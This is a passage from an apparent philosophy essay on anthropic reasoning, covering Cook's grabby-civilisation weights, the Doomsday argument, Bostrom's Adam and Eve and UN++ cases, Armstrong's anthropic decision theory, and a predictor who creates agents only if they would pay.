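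Space is also limited, so once civilisations are common enough to fill it, adding more doesn't increase the total space they occupy. Tomasik thought rare life much more plausible to begin with, so he concluded that we should act as if Earth is moderately rare, with no similar planets elsewhere in our supercluster of galaxies but some not far beyond the region we can expect to colonise.

The decision-relevance proposal sketches how several of the weights change as civilisations become more common. A toy model reproduces the shapes of its curves. Let d be the average number of rivals for the region our descendants could settle. The actual number varies randomly around d, and all civilisations present share the region equally, so our expected share is (1 − e^(−d))/d. Suppose also that we would already have seen each rival with a 1% chance, so the probability of having seen none is e^(−d/100).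 The weights below leave out prior probabilities and can be compared only within a column.

| Average number of rivals | Our own descendants' resources | Number of exact copies | Resources of exact copies' descendants | Those resources as a share of all settled resources | Resources of approximate copies' descendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
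| 10 | 0.10 | 9.0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 37 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 1.00 |

Someone who counts only her own descendants does best to plan for an empty universe. Someone who counts exact copies gives the most weight to worlds with 100 rival civilisations, the number at which an empty sky starts to become unlikely. If she counts the resources of those copies' descendants, she gives the most weight to worlds with about five rivals, because additional civilisations mostly divide the same space.

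As the number of rival civilisations grows, the weight for approximate copies levels off instead of falling, and the proposal assumes the same pattern for shapers, so both weights are about the same in a universe with ten rivals as in one with a thousand.

The weights in the average utilitarian's column, by contrast, are almost constant at low densities and then fall, so they give her no reason to shift towards a crowded universe. Her conclusion has to come from her prior and other evidence about how common civilisations are.

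### Cook's calculation

Cook's study for the Center on Long-Term Risk makes this comparison with realistic numbers, using eight uncertain inputs. Four describe how hard it is for intelligent life to evolve, two describe when and for how long planets are habitable, and two describe what fraction of civilisations become grabby and how fast they expand.

The most important inputs about evolution concern "hard steps", developments (possibly including the origin of life) that would usually take far longer than a planet's habitable lifetime. With n hard steps, the chance of completing them all within time t grows roughly as t^n. Cook uses three priors for n. The middle one gives about even odds that a volume the size of the observable universe contains fewer than one civilisation on average, if none prevents another from arising. The bullish prior favours fewer hard steps, which implies more life,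 and the bearish prior does the reverse.

Expanding civilisations prevent later ones from appearing in the space they take. Cook calculates how much space remains using a formula from a 2015 paper by S. J. Olson. If m is the average number of expanding civilisations that could have reached a given place by some date, the chance that the place is still free is e^(−m). The same exponential cut off large values of f in the 2019 model. Under the middle prior, 26% of the probability falls on worlds so crowded that nobody at our date would see an empty sky, and all the rules exclude these worlds.

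For the remaining worlds, let:

- N be the number of civilisations like ours that see an empty sky
- C be the number of all civilisations that appear
- E be the fraction of civilisations that go on to expand
- V be the space that an expanding civilisation from Earth would eventually hold
- S be the fraction of space that all expanding civilisations would eventually hold.

Each rule multiplies the prior probability of a world by a different combination of these. The last three columns give the resulting share of credence, or of decision weight for ADT, on our being alone in the observable universe:

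| Rule | Multiplier | Bullish prior | Middle prior | Bearish prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | N | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| ADT, total utilitarian | E × N × V | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| SSA, members of civilisations that have not expanded | N/C | 64% | 85% | 92% |
| SSA, all observers | N/S | 68% | 89% | 95% |
| ADT, average utilitarian | E × N × V/S | 70% | 89% | 94% |

The choice of rule matters far more here than the choice of prior. Changing the prior moves the last three rows by less than 30 percentage points and hardly moves the first two, whereas changing the rule can turn near-certainty that alien civilisations exist into a strong presumption that they don't. Even two ADT users should plan for opposite kinds of universe if one adds up welfare and the other averages it.

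Cook reports that his SIA result agrees with earlier work by Olson and Toby Ord, who also found that SIA divides the prior probability of each value of E by that value. If civilisations are ten times less likely to expand, ten times as many can exist without filling the sky, so SIA favours low values of E. This is a more exact form of Grace's argument. ADT here multiplies by E, because a copy counts only in proportion to the chance that its civilisation expands, and this cancels the effect.

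The total utilitarian's weights can also match ordinary SIA credences. Suppose every expanding civilisation spends a fixed fraction of its resources on simulating its own past, and these simulations contain most of the people with our evidence. The number of such people is then proportional to E × N × V, which is the total utilitarian's multiplier. Under the same assumptions, SSA with all observers in the reference class gives the average utilitarian's weights. These matches hold only for someone who thinks she is probably in a simulation.

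### Seven thousand neighbours or 150

Cook describes two worlds from his calculations to show what the weights favour. The first makes our evidence most likely, both under SIA and under SSA with the narrower of the table's two reference classes. A total utilitarian using ADT would bet on the second.

| | High-likelihood world | High decision-worthiness world |
|---|---|---|
| Expanding civilisations per observable-universe volume | about 7,000 | about 150 |
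| Civilisations that go on to expand | 2.5% | 90% |
| Share of our future light cone that a civilisation from Earth would get | 0.1% | 31% |
| Median time until we could see another expanding civilisation | 1.5 billion years | 20 billion years |

Our future light cone is everything that a signal sent from Earth now could ever reach. A copy in the second world is 36 times as likely to belong to a civilisation that expands, and that civilisation gets a share 310 times as large. Each copy therefore counts about 11,000 times as much as one in the first world.

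The first world partly offsets this by having many more civilisations. If 2.5% of them produce 7,000 expanding ones, there must be about 280,000 in all, compared with about 170 in the second world. If the same fraction of civilisations resembled ours in both worlds, the first would have about 1,700 times as many copies, too few to offset a factor of 11,000. The second world would have between six and seven times the first one's weight, before we consider their prior probabilities.

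The figure of 150 is for a single world. Cook's estimate for the total utilitarian, across all the worlds in his calculation, is around 40 expanding civilisations in the region we could ever affect. That region is about 4.5% of the volume of the observable universe, so 40 there corresponds to about 900 in the whole observable universe. Resource-weighting therefore still leads her to plan for other expanding civilisations, though for fewer than in the world with the most weight under SIA.

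These results assume that civilisations leave each other alone. In one of Cook's variations, they may fight for everything within reach, and each one's chance of winning is proportional to its size. War wastes resources, so a total utilitarian who thinks war is very likely should plan for an empty universe. In another variation, civilisations trade. Trade lets an average utilitarian's descendants influence resources they don't own, so she should plan for many neighbours if the gains are large enough. Cook offers both variations as toy examples, but they show that either kind of utilitarian could reverse her conclusion without changing her values.

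### Are we early?

Cook's conclusion under SSA differs from that of Robin Hanson and three co-authors, whose model he extends. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness* (2021), they also reason, at least implicitly, as if we were a random civilisation, but they conclude that expanding aliens are on their way.

Their argument starts from the hard steps. Small, dim stars called red dwarfs can last for trillions of years, far longer than the Sun. Suppose that half of all planets are habitable for 5 billion years and half for 100 billion. With one hard step, a civilisation is 20 times as likely to appear on a long-lived planet as on a short-lived one, so one civilisation in 21 appears on a short-lived planet like ours. With six hard steps, the ratio is 20^6, and only one in 64 million does. Most civilisations would also appear long after our date, so we would be extremely early.

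The puzzle disappears if expanding civilisations will soon fill the universe. Nobody will then get to use those extra billions of years, so our date is no longer unusual among civilisations that arise in empty space. The paper presents it as an advantage that this explanation doesn't require advanced life elsewhere to follow an evolutionary path close to ours.

But we could also be typical if there are few hard steps, or if planets around long-lived stars don't stay habitable for long. Red dwarfs are dim, so a planet has to orbit close to one to have liquid water. This exposes it to flares and may leave one side permanently facing the star. Cook's prior is already weighted against such planets staying habitable for long, and SSA shifts the weight much further. In one test he used a prior centred on a habitability limit of around 500 billion years, with only a 0.3% chance that the limit is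 below 10 billion. Applying SSA raised that chance to 55%, and the credence that we are alone was still about 58%.

Ruling out a low maximum habitable lifetime has a larger effect. With deliberately flat priors on the inputs and a maximum of at least 30 billion years, SSA gives a 59% probability that we are alone. This falls to 40% if we assume only that we don't live inside an expanding civilisation's territory and allow that we might have missed a distant one. Astronomers could therefore change an SSA user's mind by showing that planets around red dwarfs can support advanced life.

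Cook also argues that Hanson and his co-authors change reference class partway through. To estimate the number of hard steps, they compare us only with observers on planets habitable for about as long as Earth, which suggests three to eight steps. To show that we are early, they compare us with all advanced life. If they kept to the first class, we wouldn't be especially early, since star formation is ending and nearly all life on such planets will appear within the next 50 billion years. If they used the second class throughout and assumed that long-lived planets are habitable, our position would be evidence for only one hard step.

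In *Cook’s Critique of Our Earliness Argument*, Hanson called the analysis impressive and replied to this appendix rather than to the study's main comparison of anthropic rules. Cook's objection is somewhat persuasive, because the reference class is supposed to stay fixed while the evidence changes. But if someone estimated the number of hard steps from biology instead of from when we appeared, the earliness argument would need only one reference class. They would still have to explain why a deadline is more plausible than red dwarfs being barren.

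Whether red dwarfs have habitable planets matters little to someone who uses SIA or who combines ADT with total utilitarianism, because their weights favour alien neighbours either way.

### Would someone else take our place?

Cook expects that if we ever see another expanding civilisation, it will most likely be hundreds of millions of years from now. He thinks the results matter today mainly for the design of advanced AI, whose values or commitments might last until such a meeting. The weights also affect the more general question of how much it matters that our own civilisation survives.

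According to the civ-saturation hypothesis, expanding civilisations will take most of the available resources whether or not humanity becomes one of them. The first attempt to evaluate it concluded that, for people who accept some form of EDT, other civilisations would take about 84% of what our descendants would have had. The 2019 model gives a more conservative estimate of 64%.

That model includes a simple formula for the value of our future:

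value = s × p × (v − q × a)

Here s is the amount of space we would settle if we survived, p is the probability that we survive, and q is the fraction of that space that other civilisations would otherwise have taken. A unit of space has value v if we settle it and a if they do. Raising p is worth s × (v − q × a) per unit of increase, and raising v, by making our civilisation better, is worth s × p, so only the value of raising p depends on q.

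The table shows how much an increase in our chance of survival is worth, compared with its worth if nobody could replace us. The first column of results is for an SSA user who is 85% confident that we are alone, so their q can be at most 0.15.

| Value of others' use of space, relative to ours | q = 0.15 | q = 0.64 | q = 0.84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Half as good | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
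| Worthless | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| As bad as ours is good | 1.15 | 1.64 | 1.84 |

If aliens would do as much good as we would, a high q is a reason to work on improving our civilisation instead of keeping it alive. If they would do harm, a high q makes our survival more important. Some people, including Tomasik, expect that even our expansion would create more suffering than it prevents. With a q of 0.64, it would still be better for us to expand if other civilisations would be more than about 1.6 times as bad as ours.

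Replacement also takes time, and galaxies are moving out of reach as the universe expands. A civilisation that appears 10 billion years from now could reach only 15% of the volume that we can. Tomasik put the chance that others would eventually colonise our part of space at no more than about 70%. He noted that if they are rare as well as late, they might fill only small patches of it.

The estimates of q also assume that our replacements' choices are independent of ours. This is reasonable if our choices are linked only with those of exact copies, who make up a tiny fraction of civilisations. But if the people who shape every civilisation choose alike, and survival depends on what they choose, then if ours made the fatal choice, the others would too, and nobody would be left to replace us. An agent who treats all these people's choices as linked to hers gives a lot of weight to worlds with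 many civilisations, but she can't also assume that those civilisations would survive if she chose wrongly.

For a total utilitarian who counts only exact copies, the answer depends above all on how good aliens' use of space would be compared with ours. It also depends on whether civilisations can travel between galaxies and when habitable planets formed, but hardly at all on the number of hard steps or the habitability of red dwarfs. Telescopes can help date planet formation, but nobody has direct evidence about what aliens value.

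## What changes when the outcome settles how many other observers exist?

Whether humanity survives will settle how many people ever live, but you exist either way. Under SSA, your place among all the people who will ever live is still evidence about how many there will be, and it favours a small number.

### The Doomsday argument

*The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe* (Bostrom 2001) gives a version of this argument with round numbers. About 60 billion people were born before you. Suppose that either 200 billion or 200 trillion people will ever live, and that after considering asteroids, nuclear war and other threats, you give the smaller total a probability of 5%. Under SSA, you reason as if you were a random member of the species. Your chance of having your birth rank (your place in the order of births) is then 1 in 200 billion if the total is small and 1 in 200 trillion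 if it is large, so your rank is a thousand times more likely on the smaller total. Weighing 0.05 × 1,000 against 0.95 × 1 raises the probability of the smaller total from 5% to 98%.

The argument is about how many people will ever live, not how long humanity will last, since a small population could last for a very long time. It also assumes that we are alone. If the reference class includes many aliens, a larger human population makes it more likely that you would be human, and Bostrom thinks this compensates for the shift.

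SIA cancels the argument completely. Before you consider your rank, SIA favours the larger total by a factor of 1,000, because a thousand times as many people exist in that case. Your rank then favours the smaller total by the same factor, so the probability returns to 5%. Ken Olum defends this reply in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* and credits Dennis Dieks with the original idea. Bostrom and Ćirković (2003), in *The Doomsday argument and the self-indication assumption*, reject Olum's defence of SIA but hold that one can consistently reject the Doomsday argument too.

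One way to keep the probability at 5% is to narrow the reference class. If it contains only people with exactly your evidence, everyone in it has your birth rank. Your evidence is then equally likely under both totals, so the probability doesn't change.

### Two coupons

Armstrong admits in *The Doomsday argument in anthropic decision theory* that for some time he had found no good way to express the argument in ADT. The version in his 2017 paper uses two independent events, X and Y, with the same probability. If X happens, humanity survives and its total population is large; otherwise the total is small. Y has nothing to do with survival. An agent can have either a coupon that pays £1 if X happens or one that pays £1 if Y happens.

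Suppose that each event has a probability of 1/2, and that 1,000 people will ever live if X happens and 100 if it doesn't. An average utilitarian divides the £1 by the number of people who ever live:

| Outcome | Probability | People | Gain in the average from the X coupon | Gain in the average from the Y coupon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 1/4 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| X only | 1/4 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0 |
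| Y only | 1/4 | 100 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Neither | 1/4 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected gain | | | 0.0005 | 0.00275 |

She values the Y coupon 5.5 times as much as the X coupon. A selfish SSA user who knows that she is one of the first 100 people has the same preference. She weighs 1/2 × 1/1,000 for X against 1/2 × 1/100 for not-X, so her credence in X is 1/11. Her credence in Y is still 1/2, 5.5 times as high.

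But the average utilitarian has used a probability of 1/2 for X throughout. She prefers the Y coupon because the X coupon pays only when there are 1,000 people to average over, while the Y coupon may pay when there are only 100. If the winning coupon instead pays £1 to every person who ever lives, the average rises by £1 whatever the population, so she no longer prefers either coupon. The SSA user still wants the Y coupon, because she still thinks humanity will probably die out.

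A total utilitarian values each of the original coupons at 50p and is also indifferent between them.

The average utilitarian's preference doesn't depend on copies or linked decisions either. One person chooses one coupon, and she would choose the same one under CDT. Armstrong came to this view in *Doomsday argument for anthropic decision theory*, calling the result a non-anthropic effect of her preferences. ADT may lead some selfish agents to behave like average utilitarians, but it doesn't strengthen the effect.

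In a later post, *Anthropic paradoxes transposed into Anthropic Decision Theory*, Armstrong applies the same idea to saving resources. A disaster in ten years has a 50% chance of ending humanity, and an agent can consume some resources now or a larger amount in 20 years. A selfish person waits if the later amount is more than twice as large. With the populations above, an average utilitarian waits only if the later amount is more than 11 times as large (1 + 1,000/100). Anyone who mistook her for a selfish person would conclude that she put humanity's chance of survival at 1 in 11, which is the SSA figure.

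### Adam, Eve and the deer

Nobody chooses the size of the population in the Doomsday argument, but the agents do in Bostrom's Adam and Eve cases, where SSA gives even stranger results.

Adam and Eve are the first two people, and they know that if Eve has a child they will have billions of descendants. A serpent tells them not to worry about pregnancy, because it would be an extraordinary coincidence for them to be the first two of billions of people, whereas they are certain to be the first two if no one else ever exists. If the ordinary chance of pregnancy is 1/2 and a child would lead to a total of two billion people, SSA lowers the chance to about one in a billion, no matter how much Eve knows about human reproduction.

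In the next case, Adam and Eve have a foolproof way of producing a child. Adam is tired of hunting, so he and Eve firmly resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave that morning. The ordinary chance of such a deer is 1 in 10,000. But if no deer comes, Adam and Eve will have been the first two of two billion people. Adam weighs 1/10,000 × 1 against roughly 1 × 1/1,000,000,000 and concludes that the deer is 99.999% likely to come, so he stays in bed and waits. Eve can also apply the method to a past event. After Adam has shuffled a deck of cards, they resolve to have a child unless the queen of spades is already on top.

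SIA removes all these results in the same way that it cancels the Doomsday argument. The probability of pregnancy returns to 1/2, and the probability of the deer appearing returns to 1 in 10,000.

Bostrom argues that SSA doesn't give Adam magical powers. Adam's resolution is evidence that a deer will come, much as a falling barometer is evidence of rain, but it doesn't cause the deer to come. If Adam had really tried this, we should think he would almost certainly have gone hungry, because we know that many people were born after him. Adam doesn't know this, so he is reasonable to expect the deer, though almost certainly wrong. Bostrom adds that any rule based on probability misleads people in unusual positions, and being one of the first two humans is an extremely unusual position.

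This defence saves SSA from implying that intentions move deer, but SSA still implies that Adam can stay in bed and expect a deer to come. Bostrom finds this advice to Adam and Eve deeply counterintuitive. In "Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption", a chapter of his book, he treats the cases as a reason to let the reference class vary with the observer. He also considers the objection that Adam could never be certain enough that a child would lead to billions of people. He suspects that more realistic assumptions would make the shift in probability smaller but just as odd.

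Under SSA, a person's credence can differ greatly from a known physical chance. In another of Bostrom's cases, Joe is alone in the cosmos and has a quantum device with a 1 in 10 chance of showing a zero. He connects it to a machine that will make 10,000 clones of him unless the zero comes up. SSA implies that he should be about 99.9% confident of a zero. Bostrom accepts this because he thinks a credence may differ from a known chance when someone also has information about their own position in the world.

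### A government that promises more people

We might one day be able to use Adam's method. Bostrom's UN++ case is set in 2100, when a world government called UN++ can be certain of carrying out any decision it makes. Astronomers give each of a series of gamma-ray bursts a 90% chance of happening. The bursts would damage human settlements without destroying them. UN++ resolves that for every burst that happens, it will build enough space colonies to multiply the number of people who ever live by some large factor.

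If the factor is 1,000, the weights under SSA are 0.1 × 1 for no burst and 0.9 × 1/1,000 for a burst. The chance of each burst falls from 90% to about 0.9%, although no human policy affects distant stars. Under SIA, the thousandfold increase in people cancels the factor of 1/1,000, so the chance stays at 90%.

Whether a government that accepts SSA should adopt the plan depends on its decision theory. Adopting the plan would be strong evidence that the bursts won't happen, so EDT recommends it if the bursts would be bad enough. CDT rejects it, assuming that promises can't prevent bursts. Bostrom also considers a theory of causation on which a long enough run of coincidences would count as a causal link. For a causal decision theorist who held that theory, the right choice would depend on what she expected to do. If she expected to adopt the plan, she would have reason to think that it worked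 and should adopt it, but if she expected to reject it, she should reject it.

Bostrom also points out that an SSA user should think it astronomically unlikely that such a government will ever carry out the plan. If it did, either a series of very improbable coincidences would follow or we would turn out to be among the very first of a vast number of people. This makes the case less urgent but leaves open what the government should do if it finds itself in that position.

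### What the agents do under ADT

Armstrong answers that an average utilitarian government could reasonably adopt the plan while still expecting the bursts. Suppose everyone has a welfare of 10, and a burst would reduce this to 5 for everyone alive at the time. If UN++ builds no colonies, those are the only people, so the average falls to 5. If UN++ instead adds 999 new people with a welfare of 10 for each person harmed, the average is 9.995, although the people harmed still have a welfare of 5.

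The two governments would also prepare differently. The one that uses SSA thinks it will almost never have to build the colonies, while the average utilitarian one thinks there is a 90% chance it will have to after any given burst, and would budget accordingly.

The serpent's advice has a similar translation. Suppose that sex is worth 2 units of welfare to the couple together, and that pregnancy would reduce their combined welfare by 1,000. If there is no child, the pleasure raises the average for two people by 1, so its expected value is about 0.5. If there is a child, the loss is averaged over two billion people and is negligible. An average utilitarian couple would therefore go ahead. An average utilitarian Adam could stay in bed for the same reason. He doesn't expect the deer to come, but if it doesn't, the hunger of two people will hardly affect an average over billions.

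Armstrong's calculation leaves out the descendants' own lives, which are miserable in Bostrom's story. If Adam and Eve have a welfare of 10 and their descendants will have −5, a child lowers the average by about 15, for an expected loss of 7.5. An average utilitarian Eve should then refuse, while an Eve who uses SSA still concludes that she almost certainly won't conceive, and goes ahead. For the two to agree, the case needs a condition similar to the one Armstrong sets for the UN++ case, where the new people must be as happy as everyone else.

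Selfish agents raise the same problem of timing as the woman who learns that she is in Room 1. Armstrong imagines one coupon that pays Adam and Eve £1 each if they have no descendants, and another that pays them £1 each if they have a trillion trillion. If they are selfish and already know who they are, they value the two coupons equally. But suppose everyone is born fully rational and has to choose before finding out who they are. In the crowded world, a baby has only about two chances in a trillion trillion of being Adam or Eve, so the second coupon is almost worthless to it. If Adam and Eve made a commitment at that stage, they would go on trading at those odds after they learned who they were.

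A total utilitarian has no reason to add people just to dilute the harm from a burst. A burst that lowers each existing person's utility by 5 does the same total harm even if a thousand times as many people are born afterwards. If the new lives would be good and the colonies are affordable, she wants UN++ to build them whether or not there is a burst.

She can still behave as if doom were near, because her decision is linked to others'. Armstrong shows this with a decision version of Grace's argument that we will probably never colonise space. Suppose there are two equally likely cases. In one, an obstacle stops most life before it becomes civilised, leaving one civilisation. In the other, the obstacle comes later, so 1,000 civilisations arise but 99% soon die out. Each civilisation can consume some resources now or a larger amount after the danger has passed. Consuming now benefits an expected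 500.5 civilisations (half of 1 plus half of 1,000), while waiting benefits only 5.5 (half of 1 plus half of 10). She therefore waits only if the later amount is more than 91 times as large, even though a single civilisation has about an even chance of surviving by non-anthropic odds.

### Weights that depend on births

Armstrong attributes the oddities of SSA to the weirdness of average utilitarianism. Tracing them to average utilitarianism makes them less mysterious, but anyone who holds that view still has to accept them. An average utilitarian weights a fixed benefit to one person by 1/N, where N is the number of people who ever live, so every birth reduces the weight of every such benefit.

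Outsiders change her choice, as they do with Beauty's coupon. Suppose 10,000 aliens exist whether or not humanity survives, and she includes them in her average. The populations in the coupon example become 11,000 and 10,100, and the Y coupon is worth only about 4% more to her than the X coupon, instead of 5.5 times as much. This matches Bostrom's point that aliens weaken the Doomsday argument. She therefore can't choose between two £1 coupons until she has a view on how much life there is in the universe.

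A total utilitarian choosing between coupons can ignore the value of the lives that X would add, because nobody's survival depends on which coupon she takes. But if she could spend the money on making X more likely, those lives would probably determine her choice. If each of the 900 extra lives is worth £100,000, raising the probability of X by one in a million is worth £90 to her, compared with 50p for the coupon. To an average utilitarian, it is worth nothing if the extra people would be exactly as well off as everyone else. So when a total utilitarian's choice affects survival, she must count the value of the people it creates as well as weighting worlds by the number of linked bets in them.

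### Has the puzzle only moved?

Several commenters on *Anthropic paradoxes transposed into Anthropic Decision Theory* thought Armstrong had changed the subject. One called the translation a neat trick, but objected that modelling one thing as another doesn't make the second thing true. He thought anthropics and morality were separate problems that needed separate solutions. Another, who had recommended Armstrong's paper to others, pointed out that the Doomsday argument is about updating on one's birth rank. Preferences for total or average welfare play no part in it, and believing that doom is near is different from betting as if it were.

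Armstrong gives no new answer to the Doomsday argument's question of whether humanity will last. He says to use the non-anthropic probability, and that an average utilitarian who seems to disagree only has unusual preferences. Someone convinced of SSA can accept every calculation above and still expect extinction.

A third commenter defended the role of values. Suppose agent A guesses the result of a coin toss. A gets $100 for correctly guessing heads, and two strangers get $100 each if A correctly guesses tails. What A should guess depends on how much A cares about the strangers, even though the case involves no copies and no uncertainty about who anyone is. It would be surprising if values mattered less in anthropic cases.

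Another commenter complained that the translation makes a mistake look like a preference. He suggested replacing the 50% chance of pregnancy with two actual couples, one of whom will conceive. If both couples still bet at SSA odds, together they are certain to lose money. For example, if each pays 99p for a ticket that returns £1 if they don't conceive, they pay £1.98 in total and get back £1. An SSA user can answer that she wouldn't make those bets, because with both couples in the same world, the population is the same whichever of them conceives, so SSA gives each couple a 50% chance. But the commenter was right that an SSA user and an average utilitarian can do the same thing for different reasons. Armstrong first replied that the couple were choosing correctly if they valued their pleasure as average utilitarians do, but then said he had misread the comment, which was about people who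 really believe the SSA probabilities.

Armstrong accepts the main charge as a description but disputes that it is a criticism. Since he holds that even a probability estimate depends on how one values copies, he sees no separate question about belief. In the comments on *The doomsday argument in anthropic decision theory*, he remarks that philosophers who work on anthropic probability regard his paper as an interesting irrelevance because, in their view, he answers the wrong question and claims that theirs is meaningless. He concedes that he did not make the full case for that claim in the paper.

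## What should an agent do when its own existence depends on its choice?

Adam and Eve determine how many people come after them, but they exist whatever they choose. Suppose instead that a creator studies a design for an agent and builds the agent only if it predicts that the agent would give up 10 units of welfare when asked. Its predictions are right 99% of the time, both for designs whose agents would agree and for those whose agents would refuse. Existing is worth 100 units to the agent, and never existing counts as 0. The agent wakes up and learns all this, and the creator asks it for the 10 units. Nothing bad will happen to the agent if it refuses.

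An agent that takes its existence as given refuses to pay. Under CDT, paying can't cause the creator to have built it, so the agent compares 90 if it pays with 100 if it refuses. EDT also recommends refusing, though it often differs from CDT when a predictor is involved. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box is evidence that the closed box is full. Here, the agent already knows from its own existence that the creator predicted it would pay, so paying gives it no further evidence.

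The forum post *You're in Newcomb's Box* has a similar story. The god Prometheus reviews blueprints for human embryos and creates only the people he expects to take one box containing $100 when they could take two. A commenter, Aris Katsaris, changed the choice to horrible self-mutilation or a million dollars, and had Prometheus create only people he expects to choose mutilation. If Prometheus is right 99.99% of the time, Katsaris said, about 10,000 people will mutilate themselves for every one like him who takes the money. But Katsaris already knows which kind he is, so he takes the money.

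The two policies look very different in advance:

- Paying is worth 0.99 × 90 + 0.01 × 0 = 89.1.
- Refusing is worth 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 0 = 1.

An updateless agent therefore pays, and would do so at any price up to about 98.99. At a price of 10, it would pay even if the creator's predictions were right only 53% of the time.

Neither SSA nor SIA helps the agent reach this answer, because both give no weight to a world that contains nobody in its situation. Under both rules, the agent is certain that the creator built it, so it again compares 90 with 100.

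### What the agent has to value

Anthropic decision theory (ADT) uses non-anthropic probabilities, so it includes possible worlds in which the agent doesn't exist. But it also needs a utility for those worlds, which depends on what the agent values.

Armstrong's physically selfish Sleeping Beauty counted her gain from the coupon as 0 in the world where only Snow White existed. Any other number would have given the same price, because that world was equally likely whether she bought or refused. In the creator case, the agent's policy changes how likely it is to be absent, so the value it assigns to its absence matters. If that value is k, paying is worth 89.1 + 0.01k and refusing is worth 1 + 0.99k. Paying is better only if k is below about 89.9.

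| What the agent values | Value of a world without it | Policy of paying | Policy of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own body, counting absence as 0 | 0 | 89.1 | 1 | Pay |
| Its own body, counting absence as 95 | 95 | 90.05 | 95.05 | Refuse |
| Its own body, ignoring worlds without it | None | 90 | 100 | Refuse |
| Total welfare, if nobody replaces it | 0 | 89.1 | 1 | Pay |
| Total welfare, if an agent that pays replaces it | 90 | 90 | 90.1 | Refuse |

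In the last row, if the creator doesn't create the agent, it creates someone else who pays. A total utilitarian then has almost nothing to gain from being the one who exists, just as a total utilitarian has less reason to save humanity if equally good aliens would replace it. An average utilitarian acts as if k were the average welfare of everyone else, so it pays if that average is 50 and refuses if it is 95. If nobody else exists, average welfare is undefined in the world without the agent.

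Armstrong's doubt about the physically selfish agent applies here. John Rawls asked people to choose the rules of a society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they would be in it. Armstrong finds it unclear whether such a veil can extend to not knowing whether one exists. Someone behind Rawls's veil already exists, but the creator's agent did not exist before it was built, so it could not have been waiting to find out whether it would be.

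Armstrong's principles don't fill this gap for selfish agents. This agent had no earlier self to commit it to a plan, though we could add an extra agent to make one, as in the incubator case. If both agents serve the same cause, the extra agent plans to pay, and the built agent should follow that plan. But the principle about commitments requires shared preferences, and if the built agent cares only about its own body, it doesn't share the preferences of an extra agent with a different body. The case for paying is therefore as strong as in the incubator case if the agent is unselfish, but if it is selfish, the case depends on whether it prefers worlds where it exists to worlds where it never did.

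Armstrong also suspects that selfishness is unstable, because agents that can redefine it will want to. An agent that assigns a value of 0 to worlds where it doesn't exist could, once built, save 10 by deciding to ignore those worlds. But if the creator can foresee this change, it will treat the design as one that refuses.

### Weights that move with the choice

In the creator case, the agent exists with probability 0.99 if it pays and 0.01 if it refuses. We therefore can't assign a weight to the world containing the agent until we say how likely the agent is to pay, but decision-relevance was supposed to give each world a weight before the agent chooses.

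Supplying that probability doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an outside observer thinks the agent is equally likely to pay or refuse, so the worlds with and without the agent each have a probability of 1/2. The recentred score is then about 22.5 for both groups, because it always ties when there are only two. The measure of stakes doesn't solve the problem either. Paying costs 10 where the agent exists and makes no difference where it doesn't, so the stakes are 5 and 0, and by this measure the agent should refuse.

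This leaves out nearly everything that matters in advance. Paying is better than refusing by 88.1, which we can split as follows:

0.98 × 100 − 0.99 × 10 = 98 − 9.9 = 88.1

The 98 comes from raising the chance of existing by 98 percentage points. The 9.9 is the expected payment, the only part that corresponds to a difference within a world.

Weighting worlds by their number of copies makes the problem worse. Suppose the creator always builds one agent, and builds 99 more copies if it predicts that they will pay. Paying costs a total of 1,000 in the world with 100 agents and 10 in the world with one, so an agent that weights the first world a hundred times as heavily will find refusing even more attractive. Yet a total utilitarian choosing a policy in advance would pay. Paying gives an expected 99.01 agents with a welfare of 90 each, for a total of about 8,911, while refusing gives an expected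 1.99 agents with a welfare of 100 each, for a total of 199. An agent that averages welfare over its copies refuses, because the average is 90 if they pay and 100 if they don't, however many there are.

The probability that the creator predicts correctly doesn't depend on the policy, so we can divide the possibilities by whether its prediction is right, as we did for Newcomb's problem. Paying is better by 90 if the prediction is right, and refusing is better by 100 if it is wrong. Multiplying by the probabilities, 0.99 and 0.01, gives 89.1 and 1, so paying is again ahead by 88.1.

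But the agent can't use these groups to work out how many copies to plan for, because that number depends on its policy in both. Once the agent updates on its existence, the probabilities of the groups also depend on its choice. The creator was certainly right if the agent exists and pays, and certainly wrong if it exists and refuses.

### Who decides if nobody was built?

ADT works by linking decisions, and a world where the creator discards the design can still contain a decision to link. The agent never exists there to pay or refuse, but the creator had to work out what it would do. If the creator ran a detailed model of the agent, the model made a decision, and that decision settled whether the agent would exist.

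Cooper and colleagues define decision problems in a way that suits this case. A problem contains states of the world and the dependants that act in them, but not the agent. The agent chooses a policy, and a function for each dependant converts the policy into that dependant's behaviour. A copy of the agent is a dependant that follows the policy exactly, and the creator's model is another dependant.

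Suppose the agent pays with probability p. The creator then predicts payment with probability 0.01 + 0.98p, and the policy is worth:

(0.01 + 0.98p) × (100 − 10p)

This rises steadily from 1 at p = 0 to 89.1 at p = 1. The calculation doesn't require the agent to be present in every world.

Functional decision theory (FDT) gives the agent a reason to pay only if the creator's prediction comes from a system that computes the same function as the agent, because FDT ignores other correlations. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, points out that many predictors don't model anybody's reasoning. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box in Newcomb's problem and the English tend to take two. FDT would then ignore the correlation and agree with causal decision theory. Likewise, if the creator looked for a gene common among generous people, an FDT agent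 would have no reason to pay.

MacAskill also doubts that there is always a fact about whether two processes run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly where ours doesn't. If the sign means "positive" in that country, the two calculators do the same sums, but otherwise they don't. If the answer depends on how we interpret the symbols, it may also be unclear whether the creator's model makes the same decision as the agent. Abram Demski replied that he needs such a fact anyway to deal with anthropic uncertainty. ADT needs a similar fact whenever it counts linked decisions, although the problem is easy to overlook with exact copies.

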